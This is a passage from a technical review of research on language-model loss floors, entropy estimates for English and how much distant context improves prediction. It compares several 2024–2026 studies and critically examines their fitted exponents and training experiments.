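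The type of model can also affect the fitted *E*. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the formula to diffusion models, which generate text by refining a whole passage over several steps. It defines *E* as the entropy of the process that produced the data, but finds a higher *E* for diffusion models than for next-token predictors. That entropy can't depend on the model, so the fitted *E* appears to include some of the model's own error.

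For these reasons, *E* is better read as the limit of a curve fitted to one set of experiments. It helps predict the loss of a somewhat larger run, but it is weak evidence about how much further loss can fall.

### From training data to usable context

The standard formula takes the exponent *b* from experiments and does not explain it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives a data exponent from two properties of text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly conditional entropy falls as context gets longer.

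They start with pairs of tokens. Suppose we count how often "crown" appears exactly *n* tokens after "king". If words at that distance were unrelated, this frequency would equal the frequency of "king" times the frequency of "crown", and any difference is a correlation. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens there are about 67 million such pairs. Cagnetta and colleagues put them all in a table and take its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in it. In their data, this strength falls roughly as 1/*n*^β. (This β is not the β of Hilberg's rule.)

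A model can learn a correlation only if it stands out from chance. With *P* training tokens, the random error in a frequency is around 1/√*P*. That is 0.001 for a million tokens, which would hide a correlation of 0.0001. Revealing it would take about 100 million tokens. The greatest distance at which correlations are still visible, *n*\*, is where the two quantities are equal:

1/(*n*\*)^β ∝ 1/√*P*, so *n*\* ∝ *P*^(1/(2β)).

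The theory then assumes that a model gains nothing from tokens farther back than *n*\*. However long its window, its loss can't go below the conditional entropy at that distance. Cagnetta and colleagues also assume, following a version of Hilberg's conjecture, that *H*ₙ − *H*∞ falls as *n*^(−γ). Substituting *n*\* for *n* gives the excess loss:

*L* − *H*∞ ∝ (*n*\*)^(−γ) ∝ *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

With the round values β = 1 and γ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in data makes the usable context ten times longer and reduces the excess loss to about a third of its previous value.

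A model may also predict badly from the tokens it can use, and the resulting excess loss falls as a different power of the data, *P*^(−δ). The slower of the two declines determines the overall rate, so the simple formula holds only if δ is larger than γ/(2β). This means that a model must learn to use nearby tokens faster than additional data brings more distant ones into range. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and simple tables of word sequences to fail this condition.

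If the theory is right, much of what looks like imperfect learning is a shortage of usable context. A model with a window of 100,000 tokens and little training data would perform like one with a short window. Lengthening the window past *n*\* would not help until the training data grew. Once *n*\* reached the length of the window, more data would no longer increase the context the model can use.

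### Tests on short stories and Wikipedia

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the theory on TinyStories, which contains short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, which contains Wikipedia articles. They trained models from scratch on a series of data sizes and tuned the training settings for each size. Most models were GPT-2-style transformers with about 98 million parameters. They also tried larger ones, up to 600 million parameters on WikiText, to make sure that model size was not limiting the results.

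They measured β by counting pairs of tokens up to 200 tokens apart in TinyStories. In WikiText, they used only distances up to about 32 tokens, because the correlations decline at a different rate beyond that.

γ can't be estimated by counting how often each context occurs, because almost every context of more than a few tokens occurs only once. The researchers instead used each model's loss after *n* tokens as an upper bound on *H*ₙ. This bound is close to the true value only where more data has stopped reducing the loss, so they could use only contexts of 1 to 16 tokens for TinyStories and the first three points for WikiText. Other architectures, including Mamba, which is not a transformer, gave consistent results on TinyStories.

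| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, decline of conditional entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β, decline of correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed exponent, first five data sizes | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed exponent, first eight | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Observed exponent, all twelve | 0.149 to 0.175 | |

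The observed ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. The agreement is impressive for a prediction that was not fitted to the learning curves, although the wide margin on WikiText's β makes that test easy to pass. On TinyStories, the observed exponent falls as the fit includes larger data sizes, until its range barely overlaps the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues expect a breakdown once *n*\* approaches the window length. A floor could also cause this decline, because a curve flattens on logarithmic scales as it approaches one.

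A more demanding test looks at each context length separately. The theory implies that the loss after 5 tokens and the loss after 50 follow the same curve as data increase, except that the second curve starts to bend later and ends lower. When Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the curves using the measured β and γ, the curves nearly coincided. In most cases, values of β outside its margin of error made the match visibly worse. The exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, well above the observed one, and the paper does not explain this discrepancy.

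Experiments with GPT-2-style models on TinyStories also tested the condition on δ. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the excess loss fell faster with more data than the overall loss did, as the theory requires.

### What the exponents mean for longer context

The value of γ determines how much the excess loss falls as usable context grows. Doubling the usable context multiplies the excess loss by 2^(−0.325), or 0.80, for TinyStories and by 2^(−0.265), or 0.83, for WikiText. Halving the excess loss takes about 8 times as much usable context for TinyStories, which requires about 43 times as much training data. For WikiText, it takes about 14 times as much usable context, which requires about 137 times as much training data.

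| Growth in usable context | Excess left, TinyStories | Data needed, TinyStories | Excess left, WikiText | Data needed, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 80% | 3.4 times | 83% | 3.7 times |
| 10 times | 47% | 58 times | 54% | 76 times |
| 100 times | 22% | 3,300 times | 30% | 5,800 times |
| 1,000 times | 11% | 190,000 times | 16% | 440,000 times |

The lower rows of the table extend a trend measured over a handful of tokens to distances hundreds of times greater, so they should carry little weight. Cagnetta and colleagues also mention an earlier estimate of γ by Takahira and colleagues, who got 0.23 by compressing mostly news articles. With that value, halving the excess would take about 20 times the context.

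These percentages also assume that γ describes the *excess* loss. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted it to the loss itself and don't mention subtracting a floor, which amounts to treating the floor as zero. The choice of floor can change γ substantially. Suppose the loss falls from 4 nats with one token of context to 1.62 nats with 16. With a floor of zero, γ is 0.325. With a floor of 1 nat, it is 0.57, and each doubling of context removes about a third of the excess.

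This problem mostly doesn't affect the agreement between theory and experiment, because the observed data exponents also come from fits to the whole loss. If the loss after training on *P* tokens is close to the conditional entropy at *n*\*, the two slopes should differ by a factor of 2β whatever the floor is. The experiments therefore support the proposed link between data and usable context, but they don't provide an estimate of *H*∞.

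### Where the theory stops

Cagnetta and colleagues tested one kind of text at a time. A large training set mixes code, conversation, textbooks and many languages, each of which may have its own β and γ, and the mixture need not follow a single power law. The theory also assumes a model large enough that its size doesn't matter, so it has no counterpart to the term *A*/*N*ᵃ. Its exponent can't be used in place of *b* either, because Cagnetta and colleagues trained on each data set at least 8 times, while Hoffmann and colleagues mostly used each token once and subtracted a fitted floor.

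The largest data sets in these experiments made only a few tens of tokens usable, or a few sentences. Cagnetta and colleagues say the most pressing question is whether the same mechanism operates with trillions of training tokens and windows of 100,000 tokens or more. As a rough extrapolation, if WikiText's 100 million or so words make 30 tokens usable, 10 trillion tokens would make about 14,000 usable. The margin of error on β alone widens that estimate to between about 6,000 and 48,000. Much of a 100,000-token window would then lie beyond what the model had learned to use.

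But a model may not need separate evidence for every distance. It could learn a rule such as "after 'Mr.', repeat the surname that appeared earlier" from examples where the surname is 20 tokens back, then apply it when the surname is 20,000 tokens back. Measuring correlations between particular pairs of words would not detect this kind of learning. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge a related case in artificial languages. Convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detector at every position, improve faster with data there than this theory allows. They doubt that this faster improvement carries over to next-token prediction in natural language. If it does, *n*\* underestimates how much context a model can use.

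## How much distant text helps, measured on real writing

Cagnetta and colleagues could follow the effect of context for only a few dozen tokens, because they trained small models on little text. Researchers using models trained on trillions of tokens can follow the loss much further into web pages, encyclopedia articles, poems and books. On most of this writing, the loss keeps falling for thousands of tokens, by smaller and smaller amounts. The implications for a floor depend on how closely a model's loss reflects how unpredictable the text itself is.

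### Why a model's loss is only an upper bound

A model's loss *L* exceeds the conditional entropy *H*ₙ by the average of ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the true probability of the next token given the previous *n* tokens, and *q* is the model's estimate from the same tokens. That average is never negative, so the loss on text that is new to the model can't be lower than *H*ₙ.

This holds at each length separately, but not for the slope of the curve. Suppose the loss falls from 0.85 bits per character with 1,000 characters of context to 0.80 with 10,000. The entropy may have fallen much further, from 0.80 to 0.60, if the model missed most of the new information. Or it may have been 0.60 at both lengths, if an ideal reader could recognize the author and subject within 1,000 characters while the model needed 10,000.

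A flat curve is just as ambiguous, since the more distant text may contain no further useful information or the model may be unable to use it. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026), a study of speech recognition, reviews the older evidence from language models. Recurrent networks predicted better with up to about 200 earlier tokens, but word order mattered only within the last 50. Attention-based networks leveled off at around 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Later, larger models benefited from longer contexts, and Code Llama improved on computer code with up to 100,000 tokens. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) reports that altering up to about 6,000 distant tokens hardly changed the perplexity of one early model, the Local Transformer.

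### Web pages, Wikipedia and poetry to 10,000 characters

Colin Scheibner, Lindsay Smith and William Bialek of Princeton measured loss against context length with four models for *Large language models and the entropy of English*. Three were public: OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters each, and Qwen3, with 8 billion. They trained the fourth themselves, with 1.7 billion parameters and at least a hundred times less text. Their main test used 30,000 strings from C4, a large public collection of web pages. They kept only pages of at least 4,096 tokens, or about 20,000 characters, and averaged the loss at each position. (Their own model accepts only 2,048 tokens.)

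With 100 characters of context, the results lie within the bounds from Shannon's guessing game. The loss then falls slowly, with no sign of a plateau by the end of the curves at around 10,000 characters. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agree almost perfectly. This suggests that the curve reflects the text, but the models share a basic design and probably much of their training data, so they could also be missing the same patterns.

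Another check compares a model's loss with its uncertainty, which is the expected loss if its probabilities were right. The two matched closely at long contexts for every model except Qwen3, which was overconfident. A match doesn't prove that a model is close to the true distribution, because a predictor based only on how common each letter is would also pass.

As context grows, a peak appears near zero in the distribution of uncertainty across tokens, meaning that the model becomes almost sure of a growing share of them. Scheibner and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in average uncertainty to this peak and half to a slight fall among all the other tokens. In copies of their own model saved during training, loss at short contexts soon settled, while loss at long contexts was still improving slowly. A model with too little training would therefore make distant text look less useful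 than it is, as Cagnetta and colleagues' theory also implies.

To test for long-range structure without a model, the researchers counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance in about a billion samples. They used these counts to compute mutual information, the number of bits that one character reveals about the other. On C4, mutual information falls as distance to the power −0.12 over at least a hundredfold range, so a tenfold increase in distance removes only about a quarter of it. On Wikipedia, mutual information is smaller and drops more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters, and prediction loss also falls more slowly than on C4.

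These counts show that characters thousands of positions apart are related, but the distant character may add nothing to what nearby text already reveals. For example, a page written in capitals would produce correlations at every distance, but a reader can tell from the first line that the page is in capitals.

On poetry from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, OLMo 2's loss is by contrast much higher and seems to stop falling as context grows. But the strings were only 2,048 tokens long, or about 8,000 characters. That is around 200 lines, longer than most poems, so the most distant context may often have come from a different poem.

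The C4 test also fails to separate the amount of context from position on the page. Each string starts within 100 characters of the top of a page, so tokens with little context are also near the top. Openings may be harder to predict than later text, which would make the curve fall even if distant text didn't help prediction.

### The same curves with a floor

De Giuli's theory of language, in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026), fits these curves with a formula that levels off. The theory uses randomly generated grammars, whose rules expand a hidden symbol into two others or into a word. To apply them to language models, De Giuli assumes that every document has its own version of the grammar, with a switch for each rule. The reader doesn't know the switch settings in advance and learns one bit the first time a rule appears.

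If *p*(*K*) is the number of different rules used in the first *K* tokens, the excess loss on the next token is *p*(*K* + 1) − *p*(*K*) bits. New rules become rarer as a document goes on, so *p*(*K*) grows roughly as *K*ᵃ with *a* below 1, and the excess falls as 1/*K*¹⁻ᵃ. As with the coin of unknown bias, the reader slowly learns a hidden property of the source. The floor is the loss that remains once the grammar is known, and its value is a free parameter in the fit.

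| Model and text | *a* | Fitted floor, nats per token | Fitted floor, bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, C4 | 0.363 | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2, C4 | 0.29 | 2.35 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3, C4 | 0.246 | 2.48 | 0.76 |
| Scheibner and colleagues' own model, C4 | 0.213 | 2.70 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2, Wikipedia | 0.09 | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| OLMo 2, poetry | 0.331 | 3.28 | 1.20 |

(The last column converts the third using the average number of characters per token. De Giuli prints the same values for the second, third and fourth rows in a different order, apparently by mistake.)

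The fits are close over most of the range, but De Giuli lists exceptions. For Llama and Qwen, the loss falls faster than the formula predicts at short contexts. It also keeps falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where the formula's curve has nearly leveled off, and this mismatch matters more for the floor. The Wikipedia curve bends more sharply than the theory predicts, and the poetry data are irregular at short contexts.

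The data aren't enough to determine whether there is a floor at these values. De Giuli read the points off the published charts by hand, with an uncertainty of about 0.02 bits per character at long contexts, and adjusted some of the fits by eye. The formula's leading term puts OLMo 2 with 10,000 characters of C4 only about 0.01 bits above its fitted floor, so a curve that kept falling at that rate would look the same.

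Scheibner and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same curves. They also consider a hidden property that the reader gradually identifies. But they see no plateau, so they infer that the entropy remaining once the property is known must be less than half a bit per character, compared with De Giuli's figure of about 0.7.

The fitted floors also differ between models tested on the same web pages, from 0.71 to 0.84 bits. They therefore appear to include some of the models' own error, like the fitted *E* of the standard scaling law.

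### Which tokens gain from distant text

In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), Hu, Huang and colleagues avoided the problem with page openings by scoring the same tokens repeatedly with different amounts of preceding text. They used six books from Project Gutenberg and three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, adapted for long inputs. Their formula for "perplexity" gives the loss in nats per token.

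| Context, tokens | Yi | YaRN | LongLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.105 | 1.944 | 2.084 |
| 4,000 | 2.078 | 1.918 | 2.051 |
| 8,000 | 2.055 | 1.896 | 2.022 |
| 16,000 | 2.037 | 1.880 | 2.001 |
| 32,000 | 2.024 | 1.867 | 1.985 |
| 64,000 | 2.015 | 1.859 | 1.976 |

Every doubling of context lowers every model's loss, out to the length of a short novel, but the gains are small and shrinking. Yi's loss falls by 0.027 nats with the first doubling and 0.009 with the last. If each further doubling gained 70 percent as much as the one before, all of them together would lower the loss by only another 0.02 nats. The last doubling gains about 0.003 bits per character, which would be too small to distinguish from the noise in De Giuli's data. These results are the best evidence in these studies that average loss on books levels off, although the models are small and may just handle very distant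 text badly.

Hu and colleagues stress that longer context helps a large share of tokens, not just the few that depend on some earlier clue, but their figures don't quite support this. When Yi's context grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, 52.6 percent of tokens became more probable and 43.7 percent less probable. From 32,000 to 64,000, the shares were 39.8 and 35.4 percent. Any change to the input shifts the probabilities a little, and if the shifts were random, about as many tokens would become more probable as less probable. The real benefit is therefore the difference between the two shares.

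Longer context improved predictions most for nouns and adjectives and least for function words such as prepositions. The first token of a word usually gained more than later tokens, which the model can often predict from the word's beginning. Tokens also gained more when the added text repeated the five-token phrase that they complete, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.53. The 2021 study had similarly found that context beyond 2,000 tokens helped with rare tokens and with tokens that the model could copy only from distant text. But it found gains for tokens inside split words, whereas Hu and colleagues found larger gains for the first token.

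Hu and colleagues also noticed that longer inputs made the models more confident even when they were wrong, and suggest that overconfidence may partly explain the falling loss. Overconfidence in the strict sense can't explain it, because being more confident than accuracy justifies raises the average loss. Greater confidence reduces the loss on correct guesses and increases it on wrong ones, and it lowers the average only if the model has learned something or was underconfident before.

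In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how little context a model needs to predict the next token. They took passages of up to 7,000 tokens, gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters only the end of each passage, and lengthened that excerpt until the model confidently predicted the right token. The last 96 tokens were enough in 75 to 80 percent of cases. In the long documents, the number of cases needing a given amount of context fell gradually, as a power of that amount with an exponent between 1.5 and 2, so the share needing more than *n* tokens falls at a rate between 1/√*n* and 1/*n*.

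Their sample includes only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently with the full context, which leaves out many of the hard tokens for which distant text might matter. They also tried a test that doesn't depend on the right answer. It measures how much of the passage the model needs before its probabilities for all possible next tokens come close to those it gives with the full passage. Under the strict version of this test, many more tokens required a large part of the passage.

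*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports several studies in which models' perplexity on long texts did not track how well they understood those texts, as one would expect if most tokens can be predicted without the distant text. LongPPL, which counts only the tokens that depend on context, tracked understanding well.

### Patterns of surprise and text that models write

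In *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani of Google DeepMind looked for long-range structure in the order of easy and hard passages. They used PaLM 2 to compute the loss on each token in a set of documents, then measured how far the running total of losses strays from its average path. If the losses were independent, this range would grow as the square root of the length, so a passage 100 times longer would have 10 times the range. Instead, it grew as the length to the power 0.70, which gives about 25 times the range. This exponent, called the Hurst parameter, was 0.79 for code and 0.50 for lists of unrelated mathematics questions. They conclude that language has no characteristic context length and that its dependence on the past extends indefinitely.

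The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The measurements cover only the first 2,048 tokens of each document. Text can also stay easy or hard to predict over long stretches even when longer context could not reduce the loss any further. For example, if a company report alternates between boilerplate and tables of unpredictable figures, even an ideal predictor will have long runs of low loss followed by long runs of high loss.

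The Hurst parameter helped explain how well models perform. Across 12 models, loss alone accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, and adding the Hurst parameter raised that to more than 86 percent. An earlier version of the work, *Fractal Patterns May Unravel the Intelligence in Next-Token Prediction*, also claimed a link between these parameters and the gains from longer context. But when Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained three models of a billion parameters each, with context windows of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the models with longer windows did no better on benchmarks. The test could hardly have detected an improvement, because the models scored about 26 percent on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25.

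Generated text can also reveal structure that models miss. If a model's probabilities exactly matched those of human writing, text sampled from it would have the same statistics. *A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) compares more than 240,000 generated articles with human ones. The Hurst parameter and a related measure vary little across the human articles but widely across the generated ones. Larger base models came closer to human writing, although the sampled passages were only 400 tokens long.

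Tanaka-Ishii made the comparison on much longer texts. She had four OpenAI models write 100 texts each, averaging from 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 600,000 for GPT-5, and matched them with human books of the same lengths. She used repeated strings to estimate how quickly the number of distinguishable passages grows with their length. The average growth exponent was about the same in human books at every text length, but in generated texts it rose with model size and was well above the human values for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. She interprets this as a sign that the models reuse what they have already established less than human writers do. GPT-5 was close to human on an older measure, the length of the longest repeated string.

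These differences suggest that some excess loss remains, but they don't show how much. The GPT models had also been post-trained, which changes how a model writes, so their texts are only indirect evidence of how well a base model predicts human writing. Tanaka-Ishii's method also doesn't estimate the entropy rate.

### Attempts to estimate the entropy directly

*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) models a story as randomly divided into at most four parts, each of which is divided into at most four smaller parts, and so on down to single tokens. If all divisions are equally likely, the choice among them amounts to about 2.5 nats per token. Llama 3.3 70B had a loss of 2.56 nats per token on 925 stories from Reddit. The best-fitting maximum number of parts was two or three for children's stories and six for modern poetry, which is consistent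 with the higher loss on poetry.

The match is striking, but it doesn't set a minimum for the loss, because the shape of a story's divisions doesn't determine its words, and a good predictor may assign much higher probability to some divisions than to others.

In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) instead try to build a better way to measure this. A second network produces a short summary of the whole passage, including the part still to come, and their model receives it along with the earlier tokens. The size of the summary has to count toward the total, and in their main experiments it takes 512 bits for 1,024 tokens, which adds 0.347 nats per token.

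With 33 billion tokens of training, the loss on full-length passages was 2.297 nats per token, or 2.644 when the bits in the summary are counted. An ordinary model using similar compute had a loss of 2.549. The new design was improving faster, and Badger and Neligeorge predict that it would overtake the ordinary one at about 46 billion tokens. They also suggest, with less confidence, that its loss before counting the summary might approach zero after at least 300 billion. The 512-bit summary would then specify 1,024 tokens almost completely, which would mean that ordinary web text contains only about 0.13 bits per character. The improvement would much more likely slow before reaching that point.

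Even if the design succeeds, it will produce only a tighter upper bound on the entropy. Badger and Neligeorge also estimate the entropy of individual tokens by subtracting the total for a shorter passage from the total for a longer one. Because both totals are upper bounds, their difference could be higher or lower than the true value.

### How low the floor could be

None of these methods limits the floor from below, and Shannon's lower bound applies only to 100 letters of context.

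The floors fitted to billion-parameter models, such as about 0.7 bits on web pages, are probably too high and reflect the limits of small models more than the predictability of English. Larger models predict the same text better, as Greene found on news articles. Badger and Neligeorge cite 0.54 bits per byte for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on excerpts from a mixed collection called the Pile, though results on different texts aren't directly comparable.

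How much distant text helps also depends on the kind of text. The longest measurements come from six old books, and none of Scheibner and colleagues' nine collections is dedicated to code. In a large software project, a line may depend on a definition in a file hundreds of pages away, so a curve that flattens on novels may not flatten at the same point on code.

Some of the test text may have been in the models' training data. A model can predict a memorized document with a loss far below its entropy, and longer context makes the document easier to recognize, so memorization could make a loss curve fall for reasons unrelated to the writing. The risk is real for C4, since Scheibner and colleagues trained their own model on a filtered part of it, and for famous books and poems that exist in many copies. It is smaller for ordinary web pages, because OLMo 2 has about a billion parameters and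 trained on 4 trillion tokens, far more than it could store word for word. The researchers also tested BBC news articles, whose dates make it possible to choose text published after a model was trained, and they describe a continuing fall in loss as a consistent trend. But they leave open whether the differences between genres, including the plateau in poetry, come from the writing or from the models' training data.

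## Experiments that train models on longer context

Developers choose a model's window length and training data before it is finished, so to learn whether a longer window produces a better model, researchers have to train several models that differ in little else. In small experiments of this kind, longer windows help up to a point and then make the model worse. When researchers continue training larger models on long documents, they mostly find gains that last for tens of billions of training tokens. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments measure different things.

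### Why a longer window can raise the loss

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, divide a model's loss *L* into the conditional entropy *H*ₙ, which is the lowest loss possible with *n* tokens of context, and the model's shortfall, *L* − *H*ₙ. A longer context can't raise *H*ₙ, but it can raise the shortfall, because the model has to learn a more complicated relation between input and next token from the same amount of data. (An earlier version of the paper was titled *Explaining Context Length Scaling and Bounds for Language Models*.)

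Shi and colleagues give a geometric argument for a rising shortfall. A network converts each context into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. If the correct predictions for nearby points are similar, the error on a new context depends on its distance from the nearest training example. In *d* dimensions, halving that distance takes about 2ᵈ times as many examples, which is 1,024 times for 10 dimensions and about a million times for 20. They find that longer contexts spread over more dimensions, and conclude that additional training data reduces the shortfall more slowly when contexts are longer.

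Suppose that doubling the context window lowers the best possible loss by 0.03 nats. With little training data, the gap between the model's loss and the best possible loss might grow by 0.05, so the model's loss rises by 0.02. With ten times the data, the gap might grow by only 0.01, so the model's loss falls by 0.02. Each amount of data therefore has a best window length, which is longer when there is more data.

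The theory assumes that the benefit of context has a finite limit, so it doesn't prove that the limit exists. The geometric argument gives only an upper bound on the error, because a network that learns a general rule doesn't need a training example close to every new context.

Shi and colleagues tested parts of the theory on models that had already been trained. Llama 3.1's loss on web pages fitted a curve that levels off as context grows. To reduce the risk that the model had memorized the pages, they repeated the test on text full of words that its developers filter out of training data, and the same kind of curve fitted. They also estimated how much information three models' internal representations contain at each context length. These estimates were almost linearly related to the loss, with correlations between −0.989 and −0.997, although they left out three points for one model. This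 is modest support, since two quantities that both change steadily with context length will correlate strongly in any case.

### Small models and limited text

Shi and colleagues ran the direct test on a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with half the usual number of layers. They trained it with different window lengths on 200, 250, 300, 350, 500 and 750 million tokens of long web documents, and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text began to rise. Each amount of data had a best window length, which grew with the amount of data. Beyond that length, even relevant text from the same document raised the held-out loss. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the amount of usable context also depends on the amount of data, but the surplus context is useless rather than harmful.

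An artificial task shows more clearly why longer context can increase loss, because its lowest possible loss is known exactly. The context is a row of zeros and ones, and the answer depends on two of them. If the context is too short to include both, the model can only guess. Shi and colleagues trained a small transformer on 10 million examples, and it came within 0.0005 nats of the lowest possible loss at every context length they reported. Its loss fell from 0.465 with 17 digits of context to 0.061 with 50. In a related experiment, they trained simpler networks on limited sets of examples. Most training set sizes had a best context length, which again increased with the data. The extra digits were harmful only when the network had too few examples to learn which ones mattered.

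The best sequence length also depends on the test. In *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, Salhan, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2025) trained models with 125 million parameters on 100 million words, using fixed amounts of computing power. Longer sequences were often better, and they helped with analogies between word forms, but short ones were enough for tests of grammar.

### Hiding part of the input

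Shi and colleagues also looked for a best context length in models that had finished training. They used RULER, a collection of artificial tests for long inputs. In one test, the input is about 16,000 tokens of unrelated encyclopedia paragraphs, one of which answers a question at the end. The researchers varied how much of the input Llama 3.1 8B received by hiding different amounts of the beginning.

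Llama's accuracy rose until about 6,000 tokens of the input were visible and then fell. An ideal reader's accuracy would only rise, because a longer visible portion is more likely to include the paragraph with the answer. When the researchers placed the answer near the end more often, accuracy usually peaked at a shorter length, as the theory predicts.

They repeated the test on four tasks with four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. On question answering and two tasks that involve finding common words in a list, most models' accuracy peaked and then fell as more of the input became visible. On the fourth task, which requires following a chain of variable assignments, accuracy kept rising. Larger models tended to peak at longer lengths, and on one of the word tasks their decline was harder to detect.

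These declines are failures of particular models, since the added text contained useful information on average. They show that a trained model's shortfall can grow with the length of its input, but not how much of that shortfall better training could remove.

### Training on long books

In a larger experiment, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, trained models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on Project Gutenberg books of at least 65,536 tokens. The training window ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens, doubling each time. Every run used 10 billion tokens and the same number of weight updates. Runs with longer windows used more computing power, because the computation needed to relate every token to every earlier one rises steeply with length. For the largest model, a run took about 36 GPU-hours with the shortest window and 118 with the longest.

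The researchers then tested the models on predicting ordinary text, on SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tasks) and on multiple-choice questions with no supporting documents. Performance on SuperGLUE and the multiple-choice questions peaked at a training window of around 2,048 tokens, and performance on text prediction peaked at around 8,192. Beyond those lengths, performance got worse. The pattern was statistically significant at all four model sizes, and two other methods of encoding token positions gave similar curves.

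Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the decline to what the training rewards. If a book mentions on page 10 that a character is a doctor, a model with a long window can look this up when it predicts a sentence on page 60. A model with a short window has to rely on what its weights store about how doctors talk and act. The long window reduces the loss without requiring the weights to store as much, so the model does worse when the helpful text is missing.

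They support this with a short proof that a longer context can't increase the minimum information a predictor's weights must store to reach a given error, because the predictor can ignore the extra context. The proof shows that a model with long context could store less, but not that training leads it to do so.

A control experiment tested this more directly by filling the long windows with 512-token pieces from different books. The windows were as long as before, but distant text was of no use. Loss at every window length then stayed within 0.07 nats of its value with the shortest window. Both the early improvement and the later decline depended on coherent long text.

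### Reading the answer instead of learning it

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the explanation by controlling how relevant the context was. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models on exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology, with eight one-sentence documents before each question. In one version of the training, all eight documents came from a different subject, and in another, all eight supported the right answer. The table gives the percentage of new questions that the models answered correctly, first for training with unrelated documents and then for training with supporting ones.

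| Model size | No documents in the test | Supporting documents | Misleading documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 28.6 → 23.2 | 47.7 → 73.8 | 25.6 → 8.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 40.6 → 37.0 | 68.5 → 79.6 | 32.2 → 17.7 |
| 4 billion | 54.4 → 49.1 | 81.2 → 87.8 | 39.0 → 22.3 |
| 8 billion | 57.6 → 55.9 | 84.1 → 89.7 | 41.5 → 23.5 |
| 14 billion | 64.7 → 58.4 | 86.3 → 89.8 | 43.0 → 28.5 |

Training with supporting documents made every model better at using such documents and easier to mislead. It also lowered their accuracy when no documents were provided, though the drop was not statistically significant for the 8-billion-parameter model. Putting eight unrelated documents before each test question, to match the layout of the training questions, did not restore the lost accuracy.

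Some of the losses reflect a failure to improve rather than a drop in accuracy. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 50.0 percent of the questions correctly without documents. Training with unrelated documents raised this to 54.4 percent, while training with supporting documents left it about the same. The 14-billion-parameter model did get worse after training with supporting documents, falling from 63.5 to 58.4 percent.

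The researchers also fine-tuned only some of the weights in three of the models. A transformer's attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, and earlier research links its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, to stored facts. The results fit the proposed mechanism well. Accuracy was 2 to 9 points higher with supporting documents and 6 to 12 points lower with misleading ones when only the attention layers were changed than when only the feed-forward layers were.

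In a further experiment, however, the mechanism appeared in only some tasks. Small models learned simple rules from scratch, with varying numbers of worked examples in the input. Models given more examples in the input came to depend on them more for operations on strings of bits and letters, but not for digit-by-digit arithmetic. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that models come to depend on the examples when using them is an easier way to reduce the loss than learning the rule.

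The fine-tuning test also provides little evidence about the effect of length, because all eight documents together usually came to about 200 tokens or fewer in every condition. It shows what happens when the answer is available during training, but a longer passage from a Victorian novel seldom contains the answer to a science question.

### Short tests and a fixed budget

The tests in the pretraining experiment were much shorter than the windows.

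| Test | Average length in tokens | Best training window |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (text prediction) | 28 | 512 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 2,048 |
| LAMBADA (text prediction) | 88 | 2,048 |
| SuperGLUE | 135 | 2,048 |
| WikiSPAN (text prediction) | 504 | 8,192 |

Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that the best window was always 15 to 32 times the average length of the test inputs. All the inputs were short relative to a 32,768-token window, so the results measure how much long-window training hurts performance on short inputs. They don't show whether such training improves the prediction of page 60 of a document from page 10, which is the main reason to do it.

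The design also allows a simpler explanation than reduced storage in the weights. In a window of 32,768 tokens, only about 1.5 percent of positions have 504 or fewer tokens before them, so a model trained with that window gets little practice at predicting from a short input. In the control experiment, a new piece of text began every 512 tokens, so the model had to predict from little relevant text throughout. The control also made the text in each update more varied. Each update used about a million tokens, which came from about 2,000 places in the books when the window was 512 tokens but only 32 when it was 32,768. Filling the long windows with short pieces brought the number back to about 2,000. Either difference could account for some of the decline.

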